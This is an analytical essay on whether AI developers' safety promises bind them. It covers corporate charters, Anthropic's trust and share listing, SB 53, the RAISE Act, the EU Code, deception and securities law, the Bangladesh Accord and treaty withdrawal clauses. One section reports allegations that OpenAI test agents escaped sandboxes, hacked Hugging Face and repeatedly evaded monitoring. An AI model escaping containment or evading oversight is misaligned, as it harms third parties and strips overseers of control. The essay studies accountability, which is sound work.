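Under its memorandum with California, OpenAI must give the state at least 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control or a reduction in the Class N rights. The state can hire experts to review the change at the non-profit's expense. Disputes go to a San Francisco court. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, which makes it far harder to leave than the White House or Seoul pledges.

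The undertakings have gaps. An attorney general would get three weeks' notice of a change but could not veto it, so one who objected would have to negotiate or go to court. The non-profit's board can also decide to give up its Class N shares, and with them its control. The memorandum allows all but two of the non-profit's directors to serve on the company's board too, so many of the people approving a change could be the same people who proposed it.

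Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI non-profit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal looks like an attempt to do that, but its failure supports his point. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, counted 20 concessions by OpenAI and called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. OpenAI made those concessions when it needed two attorneys general not to object, and a later attorney general may not have as much leverage.

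A few months after OpenAI's restructuring, a change to the mission statement in its non-profit's tax return attracted attention. In the return for 2023, the non-profit said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, it said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, omitting "safely" and the part about financial return.

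Rewording the description in the tax return did not change OpenAI's legal purpose, which is set out in the non-profit's charter. The new wording is close to the mission OpenAI had used elsewhere for years, and in the memorandum the company agreed to leave the charter's mission as it was. The edit still shows how easily a company can change a mission statement that nobody else has to approve. The charter is the document to follow when tracking OpenAI's commitments, and the tax return is a clue to how the company wants to describe itself.

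### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's main safeguard against withdrawing from its safety commitments is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a single share, called Class T, that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the number of directors the trust elects would grow over time. The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

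Trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve renewable one-year terms. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. A fifth seat is empty. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop some company decisions but that its main power is over who sits on the board.

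Trustees with the right to elect most of a board can still lack a majority when one of their seats is vacant. In early October, one of the four board seats that Anthropic's trust elects was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Charter drafters can prevent this by giving trustees a deadline for filling vacancies and letting the trustees' remaining directors cast the vacant seat's vote until it is filled.

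Critics have long objected that shareholders can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic disclosed when it introduced the trust in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. It did not publish the required percentages, and the blog post *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. When loops examined a version of the company's charter, it contained no such override. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so loops inferred that the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

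Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it first filed in October, describes a single new Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters.

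Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that the founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, their share is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The trust's share has no expiry date.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust protects well against pressure from outside investors but poorly against the people who work at Anthropic. Many of them joined because they cared about safety and might refuse to help overrule it. But their wealth is also tied to the company's shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

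Because of the 2020 change in Delaware law, the founders' 50.1% is enough under the default rule to approve an amendment ending Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Under a two-thirds rule, they would also have needed votes from other shareholders. The board would have to propose the amendment first, so directors chosen by the trust could stop it if they voted together.

The listing also made it much easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to balance the public purpose against profit. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which values Anthropic at roughly $1.4 trillion at the offer price. Before the listing, shareholders would have needed about $28 billion of stock to sue. Now they need $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A safety organisation with a rich donor could buy that many. It would probably lose unless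 the directors had ignored the purpose entirely, but the lawsuit might reveal internal documents.

### Safety promises in charters and in policies

| Where the promise is | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The mission; directors consider only the mission on safety and security; the non-profit appoints the board | Responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit; directors balance this against shareholders' money; the trust elects most of the board |
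| Agreement with someone else | Safety committee's approval right; notice to California before changes to the mission or control | Rules for choosing trustees |
| Policy only | Danger thresholds, tests and safeguards in the Preparedness Framework | Danger thresholds, Risk Reports and conditions for delaying a model in the Responsible Scaling Policy |

On paper, OpenAI's charter is stronger on safety than Anthropic's, because it forbids directors from trading safety against profit, while Anthropic's directors have to weigh both. But OpenAI's directors still decide what counts as a safety issue, and few shareholders would sue them for putting profit first.

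Neither company has put a danger threshold, a required test or a rule about releases in its charter. This is partly sensible because a company that needed a shareholder vote to correct a badly designed test might keep using it. But the charter could set the rule for changing the safety framework. For example, it could prevent the board from weakening the framework without the trustees' written consent and 90 days' public notice. The board could still tighten the framework the same day, and update a test if the trustees agreed. Anthropic now only has to consult its trustees, whereas under this rule it would have needed their consent to drop its pause pledge.

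## Contracts, statutes and lawsuits

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their danger thresholds, tests and release rules in policies that their boards can rewrite. Dropping such a policy is more expensive if someone outside the company can sue over it. The table compares the main legal routes.

| Route | Who can sue | What they have to prove | How the company can end the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | The company broke an agreed term | Wait for the contract to end, or get the other party's consent |
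| Statute that makes companies follow their own safety frameworks | A public official | The company broke the framework then in force | Rewrite the framework |
| Deception law | Public officials and sometimes customers | The company made a false or misleading statement | Stop making the statement |
| Securities law | Investors and financial regulators | The company misled investors about something important to them | Tell investors the truth |

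A contract is the only one of these that stops a company from changing its promise without another party's consent. But that party must give something in return, and a pledge to the general public usually has no such party.

### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in April 2013, two groups of clothing companies set up safety programmes in Bangladesh with similar inspections but different contracts.

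More than 200 companies, many of them European, eventually joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which covered about 1,600 factories for five years. They signed it with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. The companies agreed to fund independent inspections, make their suppliers carry out repairs, and stop buying from any that refused. They also agreed to negotiate terms that would let factories afford the repairs. A committee with equal numbers from companies and unions heard disputes first. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the company's home country could enforce the arbitrators' decision.

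Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies formed the rival Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety that July. It had fewer than thirty members and covered several hundred factories, also for five years. Its members made binding promises to each other, including a promise to pay fees, but no union signed the agreement, so no union could take a member to arbitration.

The unions used their power under the Accord twice, filing cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague in July and October 2016. They alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers finish repairs on time and to ensure that suppliers could afford them. The brands argued that the cases were inadmissible because the Accord's committee had not properly decided them first. The arbitrators rejected this argument in September 2017, and both brands settled within about five months. One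 settlement stayed confidential. In the other, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work with garment workers.

The arbitrators also kept both brands' names secret, so customers never learned which brands were involved. A breach can therefore be costly without being public, as long as the party with the right to sue knows about it. Suing was slow and expensive. The first case took about a year and a half to settle, and a large law firm represented the unions for free.

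### How much the binding terms explain

The repair figures alone give little reason to think that letting unions sue made factories safer. By the end of 2018, the Accord reported that its factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards found in their first inspections. The Alliance reported 93% when it closed that December. Each programme counted its own repairs, some factories supplied both groups, and the rates largely leave out factories that the companies had stopped using. These figures can't show which programme did better, only that factories made most of their repairs under both.

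The government, with help from the International Labour Organization, inspected about 1,500 more factories that supplied neither group. By 2019 these had completed well under half of their repairs. All three programmes had inspectors, and the whole industry received attention after Rana Plaza. The government's programme probably achieved less mainly because it had no group of buyers ready to cancel orders. But its factories also tended to be smaller and poorer, and many rented their premises, so the gap in repairs probably overstates what the buyers contributed.

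*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) provides experimental evidence that buyers can enforce rules without a union contract. The experiment covered 84 Alliance factories, and the Alliance began enforcing a legal requirement for worker safety committees at a randomly chosen group of them first. Compliance rose and some measures of safety improved, with no sign of harm to wages or employment. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) compares garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries and finds that garment workers' conditions improved after 2013. It measures the combined effect of everything that happened after the disaster, so it can't isolate the effect of the Accord's legal terms.

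An AI developer that makes a safety promise is in the position of a clothing brand rather than a factory, and binding terms seem to have mattered more for brands. Two brands paid after the unions sued, and a brand that wanted to leave the Accord in its third year could not simply resign, as the soy traders in Brazil did when staying became expensive. Companies were free to leave when the term ended in 2018, but about 190 signed a successor agreement. A council of brands, unions and manufacturers took over the Accord's inspection work in Bangladesh in 2020, and an international version of the binding agreement followed in 2021.

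The clause on affordable repairs probably had less effect. Mark Anner's *Binding Power* (2018) found that the prices buyers paid Bangladeshi suppliers had fallen by about 13% since Rana Plaza. Outsiders could easily check whether a factory had fitted a fire door, but it was much harder to tell whether a brand's prices made the door affordable. A binding promise still needs the checkable wording discussed earlier.

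An AI company could make a similar agreement with its customers. A hospital could buy access to a model on condition that the developer follows its safety framework "as published on 1 December 2026". If the developer later weakened the framework, it would still have to follow the old version until the contract with the hospital ended. The parties could set the damages in advance, but American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A hospital that received a working but unaudited model might struggle to show that it had lost much.

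### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 penalizes AI developers for breaking one kind of voluntary promise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the governor signed it on 29 September 2025 over strong industry opposition, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

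The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, the same breach would usually have led only to bad publicity.

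The law also bans a company from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It protects certain employees who report violations to the attorney general. Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the originals for five years.

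Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Customers, rivals and safety organisations can complain, but the company pays nothing under this law unless the attorney general acts.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that runs the Watchtower tracker, made such a complaint within six weeks of the law taking effect. It alleged that OpenAI had released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

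The maximum fine is also small for companies of this size. The imaginary developer from earlier would gain $500 million by releasing its model before its auditor had finished. If the attorney general had an even chance of finding out and winning, the fines would have to total $1 billion to deter the developer, which would take a thousand violations at the maximum fine. The penalty section doesn't specify whether an early release counts as one violation or as a separate violation for each day or each customer.

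Even so, the law has effects beyond the fine. A ruling that a company broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and help other people who want to sue. It would also settle disputes about wording that The Midas Project can now only argue in public.

### Rewriting the promise first

A company can avoid most of SB 53's penalty by weakening its framework before doing something the old version prohibited. It must publish the new framework and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days of a material change. It doesn't need anyone's approval for the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

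Suppose the imaginary developer's framework forbids releasing a model until the outside auditor has finished. The board deletes that rule on 1 March, and the developer releases the model on 2 March. On 31 March it publishes the new framework and explains that the audits had become too slow. It has gained its $500 million and can argue that it complied with the law throughout.

The attorney general could reply that a company must publish the framework it follows, and that the only published version on 2 March still required the audit. The statute doesn't clearly settle which text counts during the 30 days. A careful developer would avoid this argument by publishing the new framework on 1 March, but outsiders would still get only one day's notice.

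The developer couldn't hide the missing audit for the whole month. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release each new frontier model, and the report must include how far outside evaluators were involved. A reader who knew the old framework might notice on 2 March that the audit was missing, but customers would already have the model by then.

Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that the law lets companies choose a voluntary plan and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. For example, the framework must address danger thresholds, but the company decides how high they are.

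Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It published the new policy and its reasons, which is all the law requires of a company that changes its framework. Anthropic also keeps a separate legal compliance framework, so the attorney general may not be able to enforce a promise made in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

The 30-day rule should still discourage the silent revisions that Zhu documented. A company now breaks the law if it publishes a new text without justifying a material change. But one general justification might cover a dozen changes, because the statute doesn't require the company to list the duties it removed or weakened.

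California could close much of the gap by delaying any change that weakens a duty until 90 days after publication, and by keeping models already in training under the old terms. Companies would then have more reason to put very little in their frameworks. SB 53 already gives them some reason to do this, because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. A delay would therefore work best alongside minimum standards for every framework.

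### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As the legislature first passed it, the act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies could not have avoided that ban by rewriting their frameworks, because it did not depend on what they had promised. The final version dropped the ban and followed California's approach, which includes requiring companies to follow their own frameworks and publish changes to them. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

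Congress could override both states' laws. A House draft in June proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A comprehensive bill was still before Congress in mid-November. A company that keeps a promise because of SB 53 may therefore lose that reason without doing anything.

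The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Under that chapter, a company that updates its safety framework must record how and why it changed the text, with a version number and date. It must give the EU's AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office normally receives the full text, while the public may get only a summary. So the regulator learns of a change sooner than Californians would, but customers and reporters may learn less. The framework must also remain at least "state of the art", which limits how far a company can weaken it, although companies and regulators could disagree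 about what that means.

A company that leaves the Code no longer owes the change record or the five-day notice as signatory duties. It does still have to obey the AI Act. For any general-purpose model, that means keeping technical documentation, giving information to businesses that build on the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. For models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of those trained with more than 10^25 operations, the company must also:

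- notify the Commission that the model has reached that level
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack

A company that left the Code would have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. This gives companies a reason to stay, because following the Code is probably easier than persuading a regulator that a different method is good enough.

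The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the imaginary developer had a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. A 50% chance of paying that would be an expected loss of $600 million, more than the developer's $500 million gain. A developer that changed its framework but still met the Act's requirements would owe nothing, because the fines are for breaking the Act.

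| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Both in operation; the Commission can impose fines |
| Notice of a changed framework | Public, within 30 days, with reasons | Similar to SB 53 | To the AI Office, within five business days, with a change record |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | 3% of turnover or €15m, for breaking the Act |
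| Can the company weaken its framework alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it still meets the Act and, for signatories, the Code |

### When a safety promise is deceptive

Deception laws are older than any AI statute and cover a wider range of statements. In the 1990s Nike responded to reports of abuse in its Asian suppliers' factories with press releases and letters defending its treatment of workers. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued, alleging that the statements were false. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that they were commercial speech, so the state's laws against false advertising and unfair competition could apply. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without deciding the main issue. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, paid to a group that monitors factories, and no court determined whether its statements had been false.

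Kasky didn't have to show that he had lost anything. California voters amended the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, and private plaintiffs can now sue under it only if they have lost money or property, though this requirement doesn't apply to public prosecutors.

A company can break a promise it meant to keep, so a broken promise isn't necessarily deceptive. In California, a promise amounts to fraud if the company never intended to keep it. Anthropic's employees described its old policy as binding, and the company later replaced it. The change alone wouldn't prove that the employees had lied, and a court would consider what they believed at the time.

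Privacy law offers a more promising way to handle revisions. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It began renting the information to marketers, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was an unfair practice. Gateway settled, gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals, and agreed not to apply such changes retroactively without customers' consent.

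The sum was tiny, but the principle would be useful for safety promises. A developer that changed its terms could still be bound by the old ones towards people who had already given it something because of them. The comparison fits customers who paid in advance for a model the company had promised to audit better than it fits the public, which bears much of the risk from a dangerous model but has usually given the developer nothing in exchange for its promise.

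### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over some of its public assurances about safety. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

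The complaint describes as misleading OpenAI's assurances that it:

- conducted experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight
- monitored its models robustly
- tested them in secure environments, or "sandboxes", strong enough to keep them from breaking out and causing damage

Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards from models during testing, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses it of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These allegations have not been tested in court.

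"Robust monitoring" may be hard to define. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. A company might sincerely call these measures robust. A promise that a named person would review every alert within an hour would be much easier to prove false.

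Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) and Civil Code section 3494, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. SB 53 is not among the statutes in the complaint's caption or the claims listed in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong.

The older laws have some advantages for a prosecutor. Vinyas lists the remedies Bonta wants, including court orders to stop the practices and fix the nuisance, repayment of money gained through unfair competition, surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. That penalty is much smaller than SB 53's maximum but can apply many times. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for well over a hundred thousand misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants.

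SB 53 may also have been a poor fit for the facts. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The attack on Hugging Face began during a cybersecurity evaluation, so OpenAI could have disputed whether it counted. The law's ban on misleading statements might still have applied, and Bonta's choice of older statutes doesn't show that he thought OpenAI had complied with SB 53.

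*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. He added that the company took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers may well have the same problem, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI described its own testing accurately.

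OpenAI could have weakened the deception claim by withdrawing its assurances before July. Withdrawal would have helped much less against the claims of unfair conduct and public nuisance, because those concern the danger that the testing created for other people. They rest on general duties that apply whatever a company has promised, but such duties tend to be vague until a court applies them, which may take years. Garrett Baker, commenting on Vinyas's summary, doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless California sought an early injunction.

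### Other cases against AI companies

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten counts include four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. If it succeeds, executives at other companies may be more careful about calling a product safe, because they could be liable themselves, whereas a fine on the company can cost them very little.

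Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general accused OpenAI of lying when it says the product is safe. OpenAI responded that it had built industry-leading protections for young people and would continue to improve them. Similar consumer protection claims had won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A loss that large would change the imaginary developer's decision if its probability were above about 53%.

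In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The non-profits want a court order, not damages. Much of the complaint's introduction consists of warnings from the companies' own executives about how dangerous AI could be. As private plaintiffs, the non-profits will probably have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct.

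These suits mostly concern what AI products have done, not whether a company withdrew from a safety commitment. They could still make companies more careful about their promises, either by keeping them or by replacing "we will test every model in a secure environment" with "we aim to test our models responsibly". Courts often treat general statements like the second as too vague to deceive anyone.

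### Statements to investors

Investors can also sue if a company misled them about safety and they lost money when the truth came out. The coal company Massey Energy had told shareholders that safety was a priority and that its accident record was better than the industry average. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The share price fell, and investors alleged that the company had concealed serious safety violations. A judge allowed their case to proceed in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

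Anthropic has faced this kind of liability to public investors since its listing in November. Under US law, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. The main federal protection for companies' predictions to investors doesn't cover initial public offerings. For most later statements, investors have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

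Investors might have a claim if Anthropic told them that it follows a particular safety procedure and it didn't. Their claim would be much weaker if Anthropic announced that it was dropping the procedure, because the announcement would be true. Investors must also have lost money. If dropping an expensive safety promise lets a company release a profitable model sooner, its share price may rise, leaving shareholders nothing to recover.

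Companies usually protect themselves by warning investors about what could go wrong. Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus of 10 November that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the insurance industry could cover. Within days, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quoted that warning in their complaint as evidence of how dangerous the company's work is.

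## Treaty withdrawal clauses

Governments are even freer than companies to drop a promise, because a court can rarely force a government to stay in a treaty. Treaty negotiators have responded by writing rules for withdrawal, including when a government may leave, whom it must notify and which obligations it still has afterward.

### The parts of a withdrawal clause

A waiting period stops a new member from giving notice of withdrawal during its first few years in the treaty. This helps when the leaders who signed may soon lose power, because it can keep the country in the treaty past an election.

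Most clauses also set a notice period. This gives diplomats time and lowers G, the gain from leaving, by removing much of the advantage of surprise. Suppose a treaty bans a weapon that takes a year to build. A state that could leave overnight and build in secret would get a year's head start. If it must give three months' notice and obeys the treaty in the meantime, an equally capable rival can give notice the next day, which cuts the head start to a day. Notice doesn't have this effect if the departing state starts building before the notice period ends, so inspectors need to stay until then.

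Arms treaties usually require a withdrawing state to give reasons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, a state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests, and it must describe those events in its notice of withdrawal (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The NPT's drafters kept the wording of the withdrawal clause in the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests and added the statement of reasons. They also required the state to send its notice to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004).

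The NPT's withdrawal clause lets a state judge for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 2005) argues that the right is not unconditional. The events that prompt a withdrawal have to concern the treaty's subject, so a state could not properly leave over a fishing dispute. But the clause gives no one the authority to reject an invalid reason.

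Some labour conventions allow states to withdraw only during a window that opens once every ten years. Under the Mine Ban Convention, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, a state that is fighting a war when its notice period ends remains a member until the war is over, according to the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service. A clause can also list duties that continue after a state has left.

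The table compares five clauses. The INF Treaty was a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The INF Treaty's terms come from the copy at the Reagan Library (1987), and the labour convention's terms come from an excerpt reproduced by the African Court.

| Treaty | Earliest notice | Notice period | Reasons required | Who receives the notice | Special terms |
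|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any time | 3 months | Statement of the extraordinary events | All members and the Security Council | None |
| INF Treaty | Any time | 6 months | Statement of the extraordinary events | The other party | None |
| Mine Ban Convention | Any time | 6 months | Full explanation | All members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council | Wartime bar; duties under other international law continue |
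| Paris Agreement | 3 years after it takes effect for that state | 1 year | None | The UN Secretary-General | None in the notice terms |
| Typical labour convention | 10 years after the convention first takes effect | 1 year | None | The head of the International Labour Organization | A state that misses the one-year window is bound for 10 more years |

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally forbids withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a survey of exit terms written with a future AI treaty in mind, quotes this default rule.

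Governments under enough pressure have left organisations that forbade exit. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1950s. All four returned within a few years, and the organisations treated them as members who had been temporarily absent. Forbidding exit made it easier to treat them this way, which may have helped them return.

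### North Korea's unfinished notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. Their samples suggested that the country had extracted plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. On 12 March North Korea refused and gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

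In April 1993 the IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement, and in May the council urged North Korea to reconsider withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American diplomats then met North Korean officials in New York. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the notice period would have ended.

Among the treaties in the table, this case is the best evidence for a notice period. The notice period delayed the exit, made the dispute public and gave negotiators a date to work towards. A deal the following year froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. It's less clear that the clause deterred anything. North Korea gained direct talks with the United States by threatening to leave, and might have made the threat largely for that purpose.

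The suspended notice also caused trouble later. The deal collapsed in late 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT at once. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), North Korea claimed that its 1993 notice had already used up all but one day of the three months, so it didn't need to notify the other members and the Security Council again.

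On 12 February the IAEA's board found North Korea in "further non-compliance" and told the Security Council that the agency could no longer verify whether nuclear material had been diverted to weapons. The treaty's members issued no joint statement on whether the withdrawal was valid, and Finke notes that many still don't recognise it. After North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions, but they did not end the programme.

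The second exit exposed what North Korea was doing but delayed it by a day at most. One sentence in the treaty could have prevented the argument about dates by requiring a state that suspends or revokes its notice to give a new one, for the full period, before leaving.

The inspectors provided a more useful warning than the clause did. Their expulsion came about ten days before the announcement, and their findings had started the crisis a decade earlier. Good monitoring can therefore also lead a state to withdraw, because a government that expects inspectors to expose a breach may prefer to leave first. A withdrawal clause should require a departing state to let inspections already under way finish, including any it has refused.

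### Two American exits from missile treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Each side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against terrorists and rogue states.

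The ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause delayed the Bush administration by six months. Two days after the treaty ended in June 2002, construction began on a site for interceptor missiles in Alaska. The notice period also gave the United States and Russia time to limit the damage, and in May they signed a new treaty reducing nuclear warheads. Russia still responded to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, an arms treaty that had never come into force. The clause also required Bush to name the extraordinary events that justified leaving, but there is no sign that this made him hesitate. The threat he described had been growing for years, and nobody had the power to rule that it didn't qualify.

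The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty took longer, but much of the delay came before the formal notice. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave. The United States gave official notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

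On the day it gave notice, the United States also suspended its participation, and Russia did the same. A suspension leaves the treaty formally in force while the state stops obeying it. In March the Pentagon said it would start making parts for missiles of the banned type, work it could not have done before the suspension. The first test flight came sixteen days after the treaty ended, so the six-month notice period delayed a test but not the work leading up to it.

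International law allows a state to suspend a treaty if the other side has seriously broken it. This is reasonable, because a state should not have to stay disarmed through a six-month notice period while a rival cheats. But the state that suspends usually decides for itself whether the other side has cheated. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, alleging American violations. If a treaty requires notice of withdrawal but does not address suspension, a state can easily avoid the notice period by suspending instead.

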